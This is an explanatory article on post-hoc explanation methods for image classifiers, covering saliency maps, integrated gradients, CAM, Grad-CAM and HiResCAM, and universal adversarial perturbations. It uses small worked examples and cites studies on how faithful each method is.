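# Explaining what a neural classifier has learned: class-level patterns, saliency maps and universal perturbations

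## Three questions to ask of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn millions of numerical weights from labelled examples. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, an engineer can know that a network is right 95% of the time without knowing what in the pictures it relies on. Post-hoc explanation methods try to find this out after training, without changing the network. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations by what they explain: the decision on one image, the visual traits that a class shares, or the decision logic of the whole model.

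Which parts of a given image affected the classifier's decision? What input represents a whole class? What single small change makes the classifier mislabel almost every image? These questions have the same answer for a very simple classifier, but different answers for a deep network because of how it computes a label from pixels.

### From pixels to a label

Two collections of labelled images recur throughout this research. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky documents in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 are for testing. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

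ImageNet is far larger, with more than 14 million photographs by 2014, arranged under the noun categories of the lexical database WordNet. In papers on classifiers, the name usually means the 1,000-class subset that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The organisers collected its photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and paid crowd workers to check them. For the classification task, each photograph has one class label, which doesn't mark which pixels belong to the object, so a network can score well by using whatever tends to appear alongside the object.

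A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of weights, say 3×3, that slide across the image. At each location, a filter multiplies the pixel values under it by its weights and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums, one per location, is a feature map. A layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, and the next layer's filters slide over that whole stack. Between layers, a function called a ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Without it, the layers together could compute only weighted sums of the pixel values.

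Most of the experiments here use ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. On ImageNet it takes a 224×224 crop. Its first layer has 64 filters of 7×7 that move two pixels at a time, which gives 64 feature maps of 112×112. A pooling step shrinks these to 56×56. Four groups of blocks follow, producing 256 maps of 56×56, then 512 of 28×28, 1,024 of 14×14 and 2,048 of 7×7. Each of the 16 blocks has three convolutional layers and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. Together with the network's first and last layers, that makes 50 layers. Very deep networks train badly without shortcuts. He and colleagues found that, without them, a 34-layer network had a higher error than an 18-layer one even on its own training images.

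Neighbouring cells in the last 7×7 maps lie 32 pixels apart in the crop, so any explanation built from those maps is coarse. ResNet-50 then averages each map into a single number, and its final layer forms 1,000 weighted sums of these 2,048 numbers, one sum per class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

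The probability of "dog" can rise because the dog logit went up or because the other logits went down. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with logits for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. When they maximised the probability instead, the synthesised images were visually weak.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list with one number per input value. Each number gives the rate at which the logit would rise if that value rose slightly and all the others stayed put. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network with backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, except that here the weights stay fixed and the derivative runs all the way back to the pixels. Near a given image $I_0$ the network then behaves approximately like a weighted sum,

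$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The approximation is good only near $I_0$. At another image $w$ may be quite different.

### What each method fixes and what it varies

A saliency map is a heatmap over a single image. For a fixed network, image and class, it shows how the class score responds to slight changes at each place in the image. Simonyan and colleagues set each pixel's value to the largest gradient magnitude across the three colour channels. Grad-CAM, a later and very common variant, builds its heatmap from feature maps instead.

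For a class image, only the network and the class are fixed. Every pixel is free to vary, and an optimiser adjusts them all to make the class score as high as possible, with a penalty on extreme values:

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The result is a synthetic image that doesn't correspond to any particular photograph. Simonyan and colleagues introduced this class image for ImageNet networks in the same paper as their saliency map. They adapted the optimisation from earlier work by Dumitru Erhan and others on networks trained without labels. Both techniques use the same gradient. The saliency map comes from computing it once at a real image, while the class image comes from starting with a blank image and following the gradient step by step.

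Another way to represent a class is to find a small set of pixels that, pasted at the same place on images of other classes, makes the network assign the target class. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, call this set a class-wise pattern. To find it, they fix the network, the target class, a sample of images from the other classes, and a canvas, which is the image that supplies the pixels and can be a photograph or plain white. They then search for a mask that determines which canvas pixels to copy. The search can choose the locations of the pixels but cannot change their values.

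A universal perturbation is a single small change that an attacker adds to every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) hold the network, a sample of images and a limit on the perturbation's size fixed, and adjust the perturbation until it changes the predicted label on a large enough share of the images. The share of images whose label changes is called the fooling rate. Their procedure needs no target class, since any new label counts. The perturbation may shift every pixel slightly, unlike a class-wise pattern, which completely overwrites a few pixels.

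### A classifier with four pixels

The methods are easiest to compare on a case small enough for pencil and paper. Suppose a picture has four grey pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier has two classes, A and B, whose logits are plain weighted sums. All that matters for the decision is the margin, the logit of A minus the logit of B. Let it be

$$m(x) = 2x_1 - 2x_2 + 0x_3 + 2x_4$$

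with A as the answer when the margin is positive. Brightness at pixels 1 and 4 counts for A, brightness at pixel 2 counts for B, and pixel 3 counts for nothing.

The A image (0.9, 0.4, 0.9, 0.4) has a margin of 1.8 − 0.8 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.8, which softmax turns into a probability of about 86% for A. The gradient of the margin is (2, −2, 0, 2) at every image. A common kind of saliency map multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which gives (1.8, −0.8, 0, 0.8). These four numbers add up to the margin. Pixel 3 is as bright as pixel 1 but correctly gets a value of 0.

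With the margin as the score to maximise, the class image for A points along (1, −1, 0, 1). The negative value means "darker than average", because networks usually take in images with the average training image subtracted.

If a universal perturbation towards B can change each pixel by at most 0.35, the best choice is (−0.35, 0.35, 0, −0.35), which moves each pixel with a nonzero weight against that weight. Each of these three changes lowers the margin by 0.7, so every image's margin falls by 2.1, provided no pixel goes past black or white. The A image's margin drops from 1.8 to −0.3, so its label changes to B. An A image with a margin above 2.1 would keep its label, and B images stay B.

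The B image (0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3) illustrates the pattern search. Its margin is 0.2 − 1.4 + 0 + 0.6 = −0.6. Pasting one white pixel at position 1 raises the margin by 1.8, to 1.2, which flips the label to A.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the margin | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, A image | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Class image for A (direction) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
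| Universal perturbation towards B | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Change in margin from one white pixel, B image | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

In a linear model, all the methods use the same weights. Each row after the first is the first row either rescaled by the image or reduced to its signs.

Even here, though, the choice of canvas limits what the search can find. A black pixel at position 2 would raise the B image from −0.6 to 0.8, exactly as much as a white pixel at position 4. A search on a white canvas cannot find this or any other evidence that consists of dark pixels, because the canvas has none to copy. Gradient times input can also miss such evidence. If pixel 2 of the A image were fully black, the margin would rise to 2.6, but the product at that pixel would be zero.

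One ReLU is enough to pull the methods apart. Replace the margin with

$$m(x) = 4\max(0,\; x_1 + x_4 - 1) - 2x_2$$

so that pixels 1 and 4 count only when they are bright together. At the A image the gradient is (4, −2, 0, 4). At the B image it is (0, −2, 0, 0), and a saliency map there would show pixel 2 alone. But whitening pixels 1 and 4 of that same B image takes its margin from −1.4 to 2.6, so a pattern search finds just the two pixels that the saliency map left blank. The class image now depends on where the optimiser starts. From an all-white image it reaches white at pixels 1 and 4 and black at pixel 2. From an all-black image it never moves, because no small step improves the score. A deep network contains a great many such switches, and the gradient changes from input to input as they turn on and off.

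### Small changes that flip the answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), pairs a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly with an altered copy that looks identical to a person but gets a different label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named the phenomenon in deep networks and compared these tailored changes with random noise on handwritten digits. A classifier was still right 51% of the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, but tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also misled networks with other architectures or networks trained on different images.

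The four-pixel classifier already illustrates one explanation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that in a linear model with $n$ inputs and average weight size $m$, a change of at most $\epsilon$ per input can move the score by $\epsilon m n$. With four pixels, a change of 0.35 per pixel, which is easy to see, can move the score by 0.35 × 1.5 × 4 = 2.1. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image and the same average weight, a change of less than 0.0005 per input would move the score by the same amount. That is well under the 1/255 that separates neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. (Real networks have smaller weights per input, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of having many inputs, but the effect is real.) On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, a perturbation of this kind raised the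 error of a simple linear classifier from 1.6% to 99%.

This explains how small changes can add up, but not why the network has weights in those directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace those weights to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, and take labels $y$ of +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For instance, suppose a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.2, and a tiny change to any image can shift the feature's value by 0.5. An attack can then lower the average agreement to −0.3, so that the feature on average predicts the wrong class.

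In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". A fresh network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. So the perturbations must contain information that also applies to real photographs. However, they might also add a little visible evidence for the new label, which the network could learn from. A second version of the experiment largely addresses this by always changing the label to the next class, so that any reliance on visible content would lower test accuracy. The network trained on this version still got 43.7%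 right.

Researchers dispute how much this explanation covers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are fully useful, since a network should then be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accept the role of non-robust features but show that they cannot explain every adversarial example. They trained four more copies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and checked whether a perturbation made for the original network also changed the copies' outputs. When it did not, they call the result an adversarial bug, a flaw specific to one set of weights. Many of the weakest successful attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly worked through non-robust features. An explanation based on a perturbation may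 therefore reveal something about the data or only a quirk of one training run, and the perturbation alone is not enough to tell which.

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network rely less on non-robust features. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

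where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the training loss and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations. For each training image the inner part looks for the most damaging allowed change by taking repeated gradient steps on the pixels, and trims the change back to the limit after each one. The outer part then adjusts the weights to do better on the damaged image. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack, a notable result in 2017. The method also changes how explanations look. In an early, cheaper form of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues already noticed that the learned weights became more localised and easier to interpret. A cleaner heatmap may thus owe more to the network's training than to the method that drew it.

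### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation, such as a heatmap, is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation. Nor does an improvement in users' performance show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot errors and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's computation.

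If an image classifier relies on non-robust features, a faithful explanation has to include patterns that mean nothing to a person. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect explanations of such networks to be both human-meaningful and faithful. They add that methods which steer an explanation towards natural-looking pictures hide features the network uses. This concern applies directly to class images, because their makers often add such steering to get recognisable results.

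Heatmaps also assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. The linear four-pixel classifier satisfies this assumption exactly, but the version with the ReLU does not. With the ReLU, whitening pixel 1 of the B image gives a margin of −0.2, whitening pixel 4 gives −1.0, and whitening both gives 2.6, so no single number per pixel can describe either pixel's contribution. Since any explanation simpler than the network must fail on some input, Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

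## Making a saliency map for one image

To make a saliency map, an analyst chooses a score to explain, a method and often a layer of the network, then turns the resulting grid of numbers into a coloured overlay. Any of these choices can change the map even when the network and image stay the same, and the finished picture doesn't show which choices were made.

### Choosing the score

Most methods explain the logit of one class, which can be any class the network recognizes. For a wrong prediction, it should usually be the predicted class, since a map for the true label shows evidence for a class the network didn't predict. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes a photograph of a tiger shark that ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, labels as a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead" highlights the shark's tail rather than its whole body, which suggests that the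 tail caused the mistake.

A logit map can also highlight objects of other classes. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, Cai found that the Grad-CAM map for the "tiger cat" logit covered part of the dog, while the map for the "tiger cat" probability did not. The chain rule explains the difference. Let $E_c$ be the map for the logit of class $c$, with its negative values still in place. The map for the probability $P_c$ is then

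$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \,(E_c - E_k)$$

Each term subtracts a rival class's map from the target class's map, and the most probable rivals get the most weight. The subtraction cancels anything that raises the cat and dog logits equally.

The probability is a poor score when the network is almost certain, because every $P_k$ in the sum is then close to zero and the whole map shrinks. Brightening the map for display helps only until the numbers are too small for the computer's arithmetic. Cai's example is an axolotl that ResNet-18 recognises with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1. The logit map marked the animal, but the probability map missed it. Cai therefore proposes using the logit plus the logarithm of the probability as the score. The resulting map is $E_c + \sum_{k \neq c} P_k (E_c - E_k)$, which is close to the logit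 map $E_c$ when the sum is close to zero.

A more direct option is to name the rival class and explain the difference between the two classes' logits, as with the margin in the four-pixel classifier. This suits questions such as why the network chose one bird species over a similar one. Finer-CAM, a recent method covered in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), explains a class by comparing it with a similar reference class.

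### Gradients at the pixels

The simplest map is the gradient of the logit at the image,

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

On photographs, this map usually looks like speckle, only loosely concentrated on the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues suspected in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that much of the speckle comes from meaningless small-scale fluctuations in the gradient. They gradually changed a photograph into a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified the image correctly at every step, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. This doesn't rule out the other possibility they mention, that the scattered pixels really are important to the network.

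Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradient maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Because the average of many gradients is the gradient of an average, SmoothGrad with enough samples gives the exact gradient map of a blurred logit, which averages the network's score over noisy versions of each image. This blurred logit is a slightly different function from the one that classified the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with a noise level $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged 200 images by eye, so their evidence is about how plausible the maps look. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise to samples whose pixel values fall outside the valid range, and puts the proportion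 of this noise as high as 12.62%.

Display choices can change what a gradient map appears to show. Handwritten digits in the usual test collection are always white on black, so a positive gradient there means evidence for the class. In photographs, the sign depends on the surroundings. A white ball on a dark background gives positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones, though both are evidence for "ball". So for ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues recommend absolute values. They also cap values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can make the rest of the map look black. Multiplying the map by the image makes it sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph. The product also hides black objects if black is stored as zero, as it is in the four-pixel classifier.

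### Integrated gradients and the baseline

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though reducing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

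Their method, integrated gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

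In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the change in the input, 2, gives the input a value of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the values of all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path replaces the integral.

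The choice of baseline can change which pixels the margin is attributed to. The four-pixel classifier with the ReLU has margin $4\max(0, x_1 + x_4 - 1) - 2x_2$, which is −1.4 for the B image (0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3). On the path from a black baseline, pixels 1 and 4 are never bright enough together to activate the ReLU, so the result is (0, −1.4, 0, 0) and the brightness of pixel 2 accounts for the whole margin. On the path from a white baseline, whose margin is 2, the ReLU is active for the first 62.5% of the way, and the result is (−2.25, 0.6, 0, −1.75). Now the darkness of pixels 1 and 4 accounts for the answer, and pixel 2 counts slightly towards A because it is darker than white. Both results are complete, but the first explains why the image scores lower than a black image, and the second why it scores lower than a white one.

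Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, which still leaves many candidates. They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove new versions from other sets of axioms. Such theorems justify the method only to someone who accepts the axioms. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede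 that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to publish those assumptions with every heatmap. For integrated gradients, these are at least the score, the baseline and the path.

### Building the map from feature maps

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works with the last feature maps instead of the pixels. It applies to networks such as ResNet-50 that average each of these maps $A^k$ into one number and then form a weighted sum. With $Z$ cells per map, weights $w_k^c$ for class $c$ and a constant $b_c$, the logit is

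$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k + b_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k \Big) + b_c$$

The expression in the large brackets has one value per location, and these values form the CAM heatmap, $L_{\text{CAM}}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A^k$. The heatmap's average is the logit minus the constant. For ResNet-50, the heatmap shows exactly how the 49 cells of the last 7×7 grid contribute to the logit.

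Many networks don't have this structure. VGG-16, an older network common in these experiments, passes its last feature maps to three dense layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. No single weight connects a feature map to a class. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced to get around this, uses each map's average gradient as its weight:

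$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L_{\text{Grad-CAM}}^c = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

On a network like ResNet-50, every cell of feature map $k$ output by the last convolutional block has the same gradient, $w_k^c / Z$. So Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM, up to a constant factor, except that Grad-CAM also applies a ReLU.

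Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but the last one is standard. Selvaraju and colleagues report that the maps get progressively worse at earlier layers. Cells in earlier layers have smaller receptive fields (the part of the image that can affect a cell), so the filters there respond to local detail rather than to whole object parts. The drawback of using the last layer is that its grid is coarse.

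Later variants mostly change the weights. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted average of the positive gradients, using higher derivatives, to better handle images with several objects. Score-CAM masks the image with each enlarged feature map in turn and weights that map by the masked image's class score, without using gradients. This is slow because the network has to run once for every feature map. Cai reports that Score-CAM took more than 32 hours on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes.

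### From grid to overlay

The last steps are the same for all the CAM methods. After the ReLU, the analyst rescales the values to between 0 and 1, enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and lays the result over the image as a semi-transparent colour map.

The ReLU removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative values probably belong to other objects, and they found that maps made without the ReLU located the target object less well. To see the removed evidence, they reverse the sign of the gradients and compute the map again, which highlights regions that lower the score. Some variants apply the ReLU to each feature map's contribution before adding the contributions up, so positive ones remain even where negative ones outweigh them. Cai tested this on the photograph of the cat and the dog by making maps for the class to which the network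 gave the lowest score, a flower called yellow lady's slipper. Grad-CAM++ and other variants that apply the ReLU before adding still highlighted the animals.

Rescaling makes the strongest cell of every map equally bright, whether the logit was 20 or 0.2, so colours can't be compared between images or classes. A map for an absent object can look as strong as any other. Interpolation can also mislead. It turns 49 numbers into 50,176 smoothly varying ones, but an outline in the overlay is no more precise than the 32-pixel cells beneath it. Showing the overlay alongside the unsmoothed grid and the largest value before rescaling avoids both problems.

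### The original evidence for Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether Grad-CAM can locate objects. They ran it on a VGG-16 trained only on image labels, kept the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected region. An image counted as an error if the label was wrong or the box didn't match the one a person had drawn.

| Method | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses | Classification error, one guess |
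|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 61.1% | 51.5% | 30.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 46.4% | 30.4% |
| CAM, on a modified VGG-16 | 57.2% | 45.1% | 33.4% |

Grad-CAM's main advantage over CAM was that it left the network alone. CAM needed a modified and retrained VGG-16, which classified less accurately.

Their two studies with crowd workers used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a detailed pixel map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient computation that discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. It produces sharp pictures, but they look nearly the same whichever class is being explained. In one study, 43 workers saw visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which kind each visualisation was for. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation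 alone. Guessing would give about 50%.

The other study compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. Fifty-four workers used only the visualisations to rate which network seemed more reliable, on a scale where +2 meant VGG-16 was clearly better. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

These results made Grad-CAM popular, but they are little evidence of faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) point out a similar problem with localisation. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map should highlight the tracks and will score badly against a box around the train. Selvaraju and colleagues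 also compared their maps with the effect of covering patches of the image. The rank correlation was higher for Grad-CAM (0.254) than for guided backpropagation (0.168), but still weak.

Grad-CAM was more practically useful on a network the researchers had trained to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search engine. It highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led them to check the training pictures. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The map only had to raise a suspicion, which the researchers then confirmed by counting and retraining.

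### What averaging the gradient does

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, although the later layers may treat different parts of the map differently. A 2×2 example with one feature map shows the consequence. Let the feature map and the gradient of the logit be

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

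and suppose that the logit is a plain weighted sum of the four cells. Only the top-left cell affects it, and the logit is 2 × 4 = 8. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number:

$$L_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-right corner is now three-quarters as bright as the top-left one, although changing the bottom-right value from 3 to 0 or to 300 would leave the logit at 8. Averaging can also hide cells that affect the logit. If the gradient at the bottom right were −2, the average would be zero and Grad-CAM would return a blank map.

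HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin introduced, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

$$L_{\text{HiResCAM}}^c = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k \Big)$$

where $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example this gives

$$L_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which adds up to the logit. Draelos and Carin prove that this always works at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one dense layer. The gradient there consists of the dense layer's weights, so the products are the very terms that the network adds up to get the logit (apart from the constant). With several dense layers, as in VGG-16, or at an earlier layer, the guarantee no longer holds. On ResNet-50, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map at the last layer, so the fault in the 2×2 example cannot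 occur there.

Draelos and Carin therefore removed the averaging step from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, and retrained them on everyday photographs. Grad-CAM's maps now differed from the true contributions for every class, but they still outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM's. On the ResNet-34, the average overlap with human-drawn outlines was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. In a survey of 250 pairs of maps, crowd workers mostly found Grad-CAM's larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's map better focused 53% of the time and HiResCAM's 26%. Someone choosing a method by how well its maps fit the object would therefore have picked the less faithful one.

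### A network with an unseen strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested for this fault in a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. They modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps have 14×14 cells, and permanently set to zero all weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the first dense layer. The cells in the top five rows still respond to parts of the image well below them, because their receptive fields are large. The team traced these connections back to the pixels and found that only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

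They then trained the network on ImageNet. The correct label was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. The masked network still classifies reasonably well, probably because the main object in an ImageNet photograph tends to be in the middle.

For the test they made two sets of 100 images, one image for each of 100 animal classes, with an animal in the unseen strip and another of the same kind above it. In the first set, STACK-MIX, each image joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The joins are obvious, so for the second set, STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on another and cropped the results to fit. If $\Lambda$ is the enlarged heatmap, their measure is

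$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

where each norm is the square root of the sum of squared values. A map that includes only usable parts of the image should score 0. The results, multiplied by 100, include EigenCAM, a method that shows the dominant pattern across all the feature maps without regard to class:

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
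|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each score is 100 times the square root of the unusable strip's share of the heatmap's total squared value, so it is not a percentage of area or brightness. A uniform map would score $100\sqrt{54/224} \approx 49$, and EigenCAM scored worse than that. A Grad-CAM map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its total squared value in the strip, compared with 24% for a uniform map. But scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX, so some maps were considerably worse than the average. Score-CAM's result shows that dropping gradients doesn't solve the problem, since Score-CAM also gives every feature map a single weight.

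HiResCAM scores 0 because the masked cells have a gradient of exactly zero. Its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, but only 24% of the image is unusable. The other 37% can affect the output through the receptive fields of cells higher up. Pixels in a blank area of a HiResCAM map may therefore still have affected the output, even though the later layers used none of the cells at that position.

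Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. The bottom half of the linear layer's weights are zero, and all the other weights are random, as they are before training. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every location where the image isn't completely black, including those in the masked half. This is because each feature map's weight $\alpha_k$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the weighted sum at any location averages to zero over many random networks. The ReLU then sets the negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive.

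The theorem doesn't imply that any particular network will highlight a particular unused spot, and it doesn't cover trained networks or networks with several dense layers. The experiment partly addresses this by testing one trained VGG-type network, but that network's mask is much cruder than anything training would normally produce.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers use self-attention, which lets every token take in information from other tokens, including distant ones. The grid of patch tokens can replace the feature maps in the formulas above. Cai's tests include four sizes of Swin, a transformer that averages its final tokens as ResNet-50 averages its feature maps. Other transformers compute the logits from a separate class token. The patch tokens from their last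 attention layer have no effect on the logits, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer.

Eshghi and colleagues describe several alternatives designed for transformers. Some display the attention weights between the class token and the patches, while others pass the score backwards through the attention layers. Attention weights alone are an inadequate explanation because information also travels along the shortcut connections around each attention layer.

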